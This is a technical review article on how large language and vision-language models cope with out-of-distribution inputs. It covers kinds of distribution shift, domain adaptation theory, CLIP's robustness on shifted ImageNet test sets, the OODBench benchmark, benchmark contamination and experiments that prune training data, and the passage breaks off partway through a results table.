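# How well large language and vision-language models handle inputs outside their training data, and what their representations still lack

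## What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text, and vision-language models (VLMs) are neural networks that link text with images. Developers train both largely on material from the public web. People use them on all kinds of inputs, including some unlike anything in that material. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when the process behind the training data would rarely or never have produced it.

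One example is a street scene from a marathon, which Hwang (2025) showed in *Waymo's EMMA*, a talk about a research model that turns camera video into a planned path for a car. Cones line the road and a runner passes on the right. The traffic light ahead is red, but a man directing traffic waves the car through, so the car should go. Hwang pointed out that a person may drive for a lifetime without meeting such a scene, while a large fleet meets scenes like it very often. Engineers use the term "long tail" for situations that are individually rare but collectively common.

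### How the models learn

Developers build an LLM in stages. In the first, pretraining, they split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly adjust the network's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few capable models whose developers published all the training data. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to lengthen the texts it can handle. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model on data from one task or field. The developers fine-tuned Olmo 3's reasoning version on worked examples with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with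 reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of which a program can check. When given a prompt, the trained model produces its reply one token at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls models that write out intermediate steps before they answer "reasoning systems".

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text but does not generate text. The team trained it on 400 million images with their accompanying text. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP uses one network to turn the image into a vector and another to do the same for the text. A representation is any pattern of numbers a network uses to encode an input, and an embedding is a representation in the form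 of a single vector, which makes it possible to measure how similar two inputs are. A batch of N pairs allows N × N pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for all the others, so that the model can match images to their captions and captions to their images. The team used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion pairings in every training step.

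CLIP can then classify images zero-shot, meaning without any training examples of the task. The user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. For the marathon clip, someone would have to write "a man waving cars forward" and "a man stopping cars", and CLIP could only rank those two captions because it cannot generate others.

A VLM that answers in words usually has three parts, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. An image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors. A small connector compresses each two-by-two block of those vectors into a single visual token, in the same format as the LLM's word vectors. The LLM then processes visual and word tokens together and writes the answer. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion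 tokens, and finished with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The encoder often begins as a CLIP-type model, as the one in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL did, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, which learned natively from interleaved text, images and video but still has a vision encoder that feeds tokens to a language model.

So such a model can fail on the marathon scene in at least two places. The encoder may lose the movement of the man's arm. Or that information may reach the LLM intact, but the model's prior may override it. A prior is what training makes likely before the model processes the current input. Here, the prior is that cars stop at red.

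### Kinds of shift

The training distribution gives the probability that the process behind the training data produces an input x with correct answer y. The test distribution gives the probability that the same pair occurs when people use the model. An input can be in-distribution without appearing in the training data. For example, a photo of a cat taken this morning is in nobody's training data, but it is well within the training distribution.

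*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standard cases. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and test but P(y|x) does not, so the inputs look different but the right answer for a given input is the same. For example, the training images might show traffic police by day in ordinary uniform, while the test shows an officer at night in a rain cape, whose raised palm still means stop. Under semantic shift, the test contains categories or meanings that the training data lacked, so their P(y) was zero in training. An example might be an officer improvising a signal for "back up to the last junction and go round the school".

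P(y|x) can also change while the inputs stay the same. The same beckoning gesture might mean "come" in one country and "keep away" in another. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term "concept drift" for the equivalent in language, as when an insult becomes slang for something good.

How to classify the marathon scene depends on what x includes. If x is everything in view, the rule has not changed, because a person directing traffic still overrides the light. A model trained on the web has very probably processed that rule in text many times. Only the scene is unusual, which makes this covariate shift. If x is the traffic light alone, the right answer has flipped. The same video therefore contradicts what a model has learned if it relies on the light, but is only rare for a model that uses the whole scene.

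Inputs outside the training data differ in how far they are from it as well as in type. A familiar wave from a man in a rabbit costume is new only in appearance. The wave, the red light and the runners together form a new combination of parts that were each in the training data, and researchers call success on such cases compositional generalisation. An improvised signal has a new meaning, which the model would have to work out from context. A new rule is further still from the training data. If the race organisers announce that a green flag means stop today, the model has to override its prior that green means go.

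The same gradient exists in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contrasts its test languages with Pyth, a language derived from Python. In earlier work, a few examples in the prompt had raised a model's accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is near the training data because much of what a model has learned about Python carries over to it. Python knowledge does not carry over in this way to Brainfuck, whose eight commands operate on a strip of memory cells.

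### What theory can promise

The classical result on learning in one domain and working in another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that answer yes or no. Let the question be whether the car may go, let the source domain be ordinary junctions, and let the target domain be junctions where a person directs traffic. For any classifier h in the family under study:

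target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d(source, target) + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong at ordinary junctions. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often two classifiers from the family disagree with each other, so half of d lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two domains that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If a wave meant "go" at ordinary junctions and "stop" at directed ones, no classifier that judges by the wave could do well on both, so λ would be large and training on the source could not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the inputs of the two domains look alike would not help either.

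The proof starts with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The theorem is correct but gives almost no information about a web-trained model. With a source error of 2%, half of d at 0.95 and λ at 0.04, the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 101%. Values of d this high are normal. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, show that the divergence reaches its maximum when the family can perfectly separate source inputs from target inputs, and a large network would have little trouble telling marathon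 footage from ordinary footage. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) classes λ as a term that cannot be estimated, because estimating it would require correct answers from the target.

Estimating d from samples adds a term that grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is one billion, getting this term below 1 takes about 900 billion unlabelled target examples. The theorem also assumes independent samples from both domains, but outsiders cannot sample a commercial model's source domain, and nobody can sample a target domain such as "whatever happens at the next junction".

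A classifier may still do well on the target when the bound on its error is too loose to guarantee it, because the bound covers the worst labelling of the target that the family allows, and real labels aren't chosen to maximize a classifier's error. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target, and use the difference between the two disagreement rates as a ceiling on the extra error. On 11 image datasets, with the small networks of the time, a version of their ceiling held in about 99% of cases, leaving out training methods that force the domains to look alike, and it missed the true error by 15 points on average. The ceiling still depends on an assumption about the true labels, and as Rosenfeld and Garg stress, every bound under shift needs one.

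### Why the edge of the training data is hard to find

Most developers do not disclose what they trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average openness score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Stanford University (2025), reporting on the same 13 companies, described the entire industry as opaque about training data. When a developer does not disclose its data, nobody outside the company can check whether it included a particular scene, such as a policeman waving cars through a red light at a marathon.

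Disclosing the training data would not settle what counts as out of distribution (OOD), because the data are vast and have no fixed list of categories. Researchers used to build OOD tests by holding back a few categories, for example by training a model on cats and dogs and testing it on foxes. Lin and colleagues consider this approach both ill-posed and unverifiable for VLMs, and instead define OOD by how weakly training has linked an object to its description. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise finds that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is blurred for LLMs.

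One way to be surer that an input is OOD is to train a model on data that are completely known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduced typos into a chosen share of the words. Those inputs are almost certainly OOD, but the model is a toy. The alternative is to use public data to estimate how rare a kind of input is. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub repositories tagged by language and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs take the form of plays. Low counts make it unlikely that a model saw much of a language in training, but they don't rule it out.

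What counts as out of distribution also changes as training data changes. Qwen3-VL's developers grouped their training images by embedding, looked for sparse regions and added data there. Inputs that were rare in the training data of one generation of models may be common in the next, so a result holds for the model tested and not for VLMs in general.

Training data can also be contaminated with test items or close copies of them. Developers filter these out mostly by looking for matching text, which misses training items that pose the same problem in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such items in the training data of Olmo 3, which is open. They computed embeddings for all of its later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining data, retrieved the nearest matches to each test problem,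 and used another LLM to judge whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the test problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. All the standard filters combined removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of those for MBPP.

Training on copies of some test items can also raise scores on the items that weren't copied. When the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to guessing on those. With duplicates at their estimated natural rate, 4 in every 10,000 training items, the uncopied half of MuSR still gained 10 to 11 points. On MBPP, the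 uncopied half gained about 7 points at the higher rate of duplicates. The model had gone beyond memorising answers and learned something about how one test's problems are constructed, but that is much less than learning to reason.

Developers can also train a model for a test's format without using any of its items. If they know that a benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about hand signals, they can fine-tune on thousands of similar questions, and the score will probably rise even though the model has technically never seen the test. Sharma and Chopra chose languages with almost no commercial use partly because developers have no reason to train for them. That protection weakens once a benchmark becomes famous, because a high score is then worth money regardless of whether the language is useful.

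### The kinds of evidence

Researchers who don't know what the training data covers have to study the problem indirectly. Each method suits one question, and its results seldom answer another. For example, a model that correctly names a gesture in a photograph may still be unreliable at predicting how a car behaves.

| What researchers examine | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs and drawings that differ from the usual test images | How much does performance fall when familiar things look different? |
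| Models trained on deliberately altered data | Which part of the training data produces the ability to cope? |
| Pictures edited to contradict expectation | Does the answer follow the image or the prior? |
| Language and reasoning tasks in unfamiliar form | Does a skill survive without its usual wording, notation or rules? |
| Recorded or staged traffic gestures | Can a model tell what a person in the road wants drivers to do? |
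| The public record of robotaxis | How does a complete driving system fare on real streets? |
| Representations inside the network | Is the necessary information there, whether or not the output reflects it? |
| Trials on specialised work, such as reading rare scans | Does general training carry over to a field with little public data? |

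## Tests on naturally shifted images

Most work on shifted images starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers. The usual version has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test photographs. Researchers typically train a network on ImageNet's training photographs, then measure its accuracy on the test photographs and on images of the same categories from a different source. The right answers stay the same, so this is covariate shift. The table lists the best-known shifted sets, with sizes from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

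| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 categories |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, pieces of embroidery and other renditions, in 200 categories |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs of objects in odd poses, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds; 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's |
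| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs, in 200 categories, chosen because a standard network called ResNet-50 got them wrong |

People do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original test photographs, so when a network does worse on it, the reason is unlikely to be that the new pictures are harder to recognise.

### The accuracy line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest early comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its ordinary accuracy. Nearly every model did worse on the shifted images. The points for models with ordinary training lay close to a line, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet (1 is a perfect fit), so one could predict a model's shifted accuracy quite well from its ordinary accuracy.

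In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images and for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. On one pair of small-image datasets, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Making a network bigger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. The theoretical bound in the previous section allows far more scatter than these results show.

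The linear trend between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data doesn't always appear. Miller and colleagues tested models on slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Researchers therefore have to check for the trend on each new kind of shift.

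Where there is a line, it gives a baseline for judging whether a model copes unusually well. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

effective robustness of f = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

where f is the model and β is the fitted line, which turns an ordinary accuracy into the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model. They fit it on a logit scale, meaning that they use the logarithm of the odds of a right answer in place of the percentage.

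Suppose the line for some test set predicts that a model's odds of answering correctly are half as high on shifted images as on ordinary ones. Model A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones. Its ordinary odds are 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Model B scores 90% on ordinary photographs and 76% on shifted ones. Its ordinary odds are 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, and its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. Model B scores higher than Model A on the shifted images, but lower than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

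A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, so high effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful. This happened with networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images. On a test of near-identical video frames, they averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without this training.

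Most techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data helped most consistently, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were only one or two points, and one network trained on 300 times as much data as usual showed no gain.

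### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP did much better. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that matched the best zero-shot CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy of about 76%. On seven shifted sets, the five in the table above and two of video frames, ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places OpenAI's CLIP models well above the line for average accuracy on the five image sets.

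CLIP's advantage depended on not adapting it to ImageNet. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's representations using ImageNet's training photographs raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and also raised it on ImageNetV2, but lowered it on the other four image sets. Accuracy fell most on the renditions of ImageNet-R, by 4.7 points, followed by 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the drawings and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

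CLIP's result doesn't necessarily show that it handles unfamiliar images well, because these sets are shifted relative to ImageNet but may not be shifted relative to the 400 million web images that CLIP learned from. The web has many drawings, paintings and photographs of toys. The baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet, so a model trained on other data can score above it just because that data included more images like those in the test. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) supports this reading, since it found that learning from captions didn't by itself make models more robust.

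Radford and colleagues found that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was outside CLIP's training data, where a search turned up almost no similar images. CLIP got only 88% on MNIST, less than a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels. CLIP could read printed text well, but this ability did not carry over to handwritten digits. The team concluded that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of generalisation by training on so much data that nearly everything becomes in-distribution, and that MNIST shows how easily this approach fails.

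Researchers still use the ImageNet sets, mostly to compare ways of adapting CLIP models to new images. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats ImageNet as the in-distribution set, although zero-shot CLIP was never trained on the ImageNet task. *GATE* (2026), whose method adjusts CLIP's predictions using the test images, reports mean accuracies from 57.1% for the smallest of three CLIP models to 76.8% for the largest. These results cover only CLIP models and don't measure how the assistants of late 2026 would do.

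### OODBench

Lin and colleagues built OODBench, published in February 2026, to test VLMs that answer in words. They searched existing images for objects that models link only weakly to their names. The images came from COCO and LVIS, which contain everyday photographs, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which were filmed from cars in city streets. All four collections include labels for the objects in each image.

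CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each image matched the name of each labelled object. A model flagged an image-name pair if it scored below 0.05 or if another name scored higher for the same image. Pairs that only one model flagged became "simple" items, and pairs that both flagged became "hard" items. People then checked a sample by hand. The ordinary items are random pairs of images and categories, with everything flagged removed.

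The reasoning behind the scores is that a perfectly trained contrastive model would give an image x and a name c the score

score(x, c) = τ · log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] + b(x)

Here τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is high when the image and the name occur together more often than they would by chance, so a low score should mean that the two are weakly linked. Real models only approximate this, so the team wanted two of them to agree.

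The method flags many ordinary objects. Taken literally, the rule about other names flags every object in a picture except the one with the highest score, so a cup next to a person would count. Lin and colleagues intend to include such minor objects, along with familiar objects in strange forms, such as a skateboard made of cake. But a cup on a table is hardly outside the training data of a model trained on the web.

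Each pair produces two questions: whether the image contains the object, and whether it does not. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The final benchmark has about 40,000 questions, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. The team tested ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard |
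|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

On the nuScenes street scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% on ordinary items to 74.9% on simple ones and 58.9% on hard ones. Across all four collections, most models lost 20 to 30 points between ordinary and hard items. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard items than on the simple ones, although Lin and colleagues describe accuracy as falling steadily from ordinary to simple to hard for all models. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion version on hard items from three of the four collections.

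A model can score near 50% on this test without guessing, because if it consistently overlooks an object, it gets both questions in that pair wrong. On the hard items from LVIS, all ten models scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. They may have missed the objects, but mistaken labels or obscure category names could also explain the low scores, and selecting items on which models disagree with the labels tends to collect such cases.

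Results on the two driving collections suggest that category names affect performance. Gemini fell from 90.4% to 57.0% on nuScenes but only from 96.9% to 86.8% on Cityscapes, though both show city streets. The Cityscapes questions are about things like cars, roads and traffic lights. The nuScenes categories include "Pushable/Pullable Object" and "Pedestrian using Personal Mobility Device", which few people would write in a caption.

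The team also asked models to count objects and to compare the counts of two kinds of object. GPT-4o counted correctly in 48% of ordinary cases and 36% of hard ones, so most of its difficulty with counting was present even without a shift.

Asking models to reason step by step had mixed results. Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 gained about 10 points on hard items, with Gemini rising from 63.5% to 73.5%. They improved mainly by making fewer false claims that an object was present, and did not find more of the objects that were there. Even on ordinary items, GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 78.1% and Llama-3.2 fell by 18 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning from a wrong first impression can make the error worse, but that wouldn't explain such a large fall on easy questions. Their scoring may be part of the cause, since it is based on finding the words "yes" and "no" in the reply, and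 a long chain of reasoning can easily contain both.

### Are the hard items new or just hard?

OODBench selects items that CLIP and BLIP-2 handle badly, then finds that related models also do badly on them. Some of the tested models are closely related to the two used for selection. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, uses a CLIP network as its image encoder. Items chosen this way will be hard whether or not they are rare in training data.

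Low scores on a test filtered against existing models can reflect the weaknesses of one generation of models. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than the ResNet-50 used to choose ImageNet-A's images scored close to chance on it. Among stronger networks, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Swag, a test of common sense in language, was also filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert, and two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. OODBench may turn out to be another example.

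Some design choices make this worse. Lin and colleagues tried using one to four scoring models to pick items. The tested models did worst on the items picked by two, which the team took as a sign that two gave the best approximation to OOD data. This reasoning assumes that models do worse on OOD data, which the benchmark is supposed to show. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed accuracy on COCO by at most about 2 points, but the replacements were also trained to match images with text, so they could easily share weaknesses with the originals.

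To support treating the items as OOD, Lin and colleagues took 50 open models trained on COCO, applied their selection rules to COCO's training images, and checked whether any text used to train each model mentioned the flagged object in that image. For 49 of the 50, the overlap was at most 5%, with 95% confidence. They infer that the items would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable models. With a stricter limit of 2%, only 27 of the 50 passed. They also found that items picked from COCO's training images had nearly the same distribution as items picked from its validation images, which the benchmark uses.

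This shows that captions often leave out minor objects, but not that the models had rarely learned about them, because a cup missing from one photograph's caption may appear in the captions of thousands of others. All 50 models had also trained on COCO images, so new COCO images come from the same process as part of their training data, which is close to the definition of in-distribution. The 50 models belong to only about 14 families, many with overlapping training data, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 independent models would be. The check also covers only COCO, not the two driving collections.

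The training data for GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so the team relies on the models' behaviour as evidence. Both models did significantly worse on the flagged items, and their scores fell by amounts similar to those of two open models. But any sufficiently hard set of questions could produce the same pattern.

The strongest part of the defence compares OODBench with items that are hard in a more ordinary way. Lin and colleagues used an object detector, a network that finds and names objects, to pick out COCO objects it was unsure about. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard OODBench pairs from COCO, about 4%, were also in this set. Losses on the detector's hard cases varied widely between models, with Gemini losing 6 points and DeepSeek-VL losing 30. Losses on OODBench's items were more uniform. The team concludes that OODBench captures a shift that affects all models, while the effect of the detector's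 cases depends on each model's weaknesses.

I would expect the same result if both sets were merely difficult.

Detectors and caption-matching models have different weaknesses because they learn different tasks, and most VLMs are more like caption-matching models. A more convincing test would use items that are rare in a documented training set, selected without looking at any model's answers, and would confirm that people find them easy.

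## Experiments on what the training data contain

CLIP may score well on drawings and paintings because it learned what a dog looks like well enough to recognise one in almost any style (generalisation), or because its training images already included many drawings of dogs (coverage). Test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers can investigate them by changing the training data, training a new model and running the same tests.

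These experiments train small CLIP models from scratch. Most use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, because OpenAI keeps CLIP's own training images private. Each run takes several days on one machine with eight GPUs, which a university can afford. Retraining a commercial assistant many times would cost far more, so almost all the direct evidence comes from CLIP.

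### Ruling out other causes

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the choice of training images, learning from captions, the wording of the captions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their own captions.

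The team ruled out training-set size by citing the earlier finding by Taori's and Miller's groups that more data of the same kind moves a model along the accuracy line but not off it.

To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed a set of images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet comes only with labels, but many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. In 94% of cases, this text included the name of the labelled object. The team then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their labels. The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP training from the text network of OpenAI's model raised accuracy but not effective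 robustness.

These models were weak. The best CLIP version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, and a real difference in robustness would be hard to see so close to zero. In a larger experiment, which gives better evidence, the team trained a network on 14.8 million Flickr photographs without any text. They then labelled 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

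The wording of test captions also made no real difference to effective robustness. Some of the more than one hundred variations seemed to raise it, but only because they lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness either.

The remaining explanation was the choice of training images, and the team concluded that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. The experiments are stronger evidence that the choice of images matters than that diversity is the reason. Models trained on Flickr photographs are more robust than models trained on ImageNet photographs, but the two collections differ in many ways, and the team never varied diversity on its own. A collection can also be more diverse simply because it includes the kinds of image that appear in the test.

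### Removing near copies of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images. They first deleted duplicates within LAION-400M, which left 199 million images and barely reduced accuracy. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

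Some simple comparisons suggested that models recognise images better when their training data contain similar ones. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised up to 69% of the drawings with a near duplicate there, but only 35% of the drawings least similar to anything in the dataset. This is only a correlation. Drawings that closely resemble many images on the web may also be the clearest drawings of the most familiar objects.

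The experiment used ImageNet as a yardstick. For a test image t, let m(t) be its similarity to the closest ImageNet training photograph. The team removed every LAION image x for which

similarity(t, x) > m(t)

for at least one test image t. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, then every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that drawing had to go. The team also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, so that each test image was exactly as close to the pruned collection as to ImageNet.

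For ImageNet-Sketch, matching LAION to ImageNet in this way meant removing 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains renditions, it meant removing 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four test sets, fewer than 400,000 images were over the limit, and removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

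A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ordinary accuracy of about 68%, would be expected to score around 14% on the drawings. CLIP's lead over such a model was therefore about 36 points before the pruning and 31 after, so near copies account for roughly 15% of it. The team concluded that CLIP had mostly learned features that generalise, because of the scale and diversity of its data.

Another of their results fits the coverage explanation better. They ranked the LAION images by similarity to six ImageNet test sets and kept only the closest 100 million. A model trained on those images did about as well on the tests as one trained on twice as many images, so the images least like the tests contributed almost nothing to performance on them.

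The pruning was also limited, as the team acknowledged. If the test included a drawing of a dog, they removed similar drawings of dogs but left drawings of other animals and objects in the training data.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, much of the same group tried to remove all the drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. They decided mainly by texture, which is fine in photographs but simplified or flattened in drawings, paintings and graphics. They counted collages and mostly-text images as ambiguous.

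They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs, though this also meant rejecting more than half of the real photographs. Sorting about 200 million images produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way because ImageNet-R, for example, is a set of renditions but contains some photographs.

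The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. The rendition column averages accuracy over seven test sets: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five from DomainNet, which has images of the same categories in several styles.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
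| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut the model's accuracy on them by more than half but didn't reduce its accuracy on photographs. The team repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the photographs-only model was around 40% as accurate as the model trained with renditions on most of the rendition sets, so more photographs don't seem to close the gap. The team concluded that training on web-scale data only creates the illusion of generalisation.

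That is too strong a description of their own results. Random guessing would score under 1% on these tests, so a model that scores 17.8% has learned something about drawings from photographs. This figure may be slightly too high, since an error rate of 2% would leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that aren't clean photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

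The loss was also confined to renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION as a whole. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain why CLIP recognises a chair photographed from an odd angle better than ImageNet models do. CLIP may generalise better, or the web may contain many photographs of chairs from odd angles. Testing this would mean removing all such photographs, and the 2023 team had already noted that no clear rule identifies which images are similar to those in a set like ImageNet-A.

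### How the two removals fit together

Removing the closest images lowered accuracy on drawings by about 5 points, while removing renditions as a whole lowered accuracy by more than half. To find out why the effects differed so much, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the training set that the 2023 experiment had pruned for all six tests at once. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the pruning. The pruning had removed over 12 million images but left about three-quarters of the clear renditions.

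The pruned set therefore contained no close match for the test drawing of a dog, but it did contain millions of drawings of other things, along with photographs of dogs. A model trained on it scored 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. A model trained on almost no drawings did far worse on renditions. So CLIP needs many training images in the style of the test image, but not a near copy of the image itself.

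Here the training data cover the styles, and the model generalises somewhat within them. It remains unclear how well a model can combine a familiar style with a familiar object it has never seen in that style.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They started with collections of about 0.5 to 10 million images, mostly photographs, and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very rough doodles ("quickdraw") from DomainNet. They divided the object classes into two groups and tested every model on sketches of the same held-out classes. All the models had trained on photographs of those classes.

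| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
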